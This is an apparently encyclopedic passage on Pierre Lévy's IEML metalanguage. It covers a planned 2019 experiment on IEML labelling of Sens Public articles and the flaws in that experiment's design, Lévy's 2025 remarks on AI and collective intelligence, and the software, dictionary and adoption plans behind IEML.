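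Lévy announced a suitable experiment in 2019. Louis van Beurden, a software engineer, planned a doctorate on whether labels in IEML work better than labels in natural language. He would use every article in the journal *Sens Public*. One version of the collection would have ordinary subject headings, keywords and summaries, and the other would have the same labels translated into IEML. The same algorithms would then group the articles in both versions, and people would try out the results.

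The design changes only one thing at a time, which is a strength, but it has two flaws. The translators would have to analyse every label and organise the vocabulary of the whole journal, so any improvement might come from that extra work rather than from IEML. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary labels the same attention. The plan also allowed for repeating the experiment with small changes "until satisfactory results are achieved", which could produce a success even if IEML had no advantage. The 2025 essay lists the benefits of IEML but reports no results from this experiment or any other. A new version of the experiment should also include a current language model working on the same articles without IEML.

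In a talk in December 2025, Lévy urged people to stop thinking about AI models in isolation. People create information, models are trained on the stored data, and the models help people create more. On this view, AI uses the collective intelligence already held in digital memory. This extends his 2011 augmentation argument to language models, and it does not depend on IEML.

### Software, dictionary and users

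In 2011 IEML had a parser that converted USLs into XML, a common data format. By 2019 it also had an editor, Intlekt, which worked with GitHub, where the IEML database was stored. Intlekt could produce tables of vocabulary, but Lévy noted that the tools for writing sentences did not yet exist and might be a year or two away. That autumn he taught a free ten-session seminar at the Université de Montréal, broadcast online, in which participants learned to build a lexicon for a field of their own.

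The dictionary now has about 3,000 words. Lévy's company, Intlekt, promotes IEML for global medical communication and helped fund the work behind the 2025 essay.

In an essay of about 2017, Lévy imagined a consortium of technology companies, universities and governments building a public platform on IEML, with libraries, museums and journalists among the first to benefit. The first community he named for indexing a collection, in 2019, was the editorial team of *Sens Public*. In 2025 he was still asking what neural models would do "if IEML would be adopted as standard". Matching archives by meaning would require at least two institutions to use the language.
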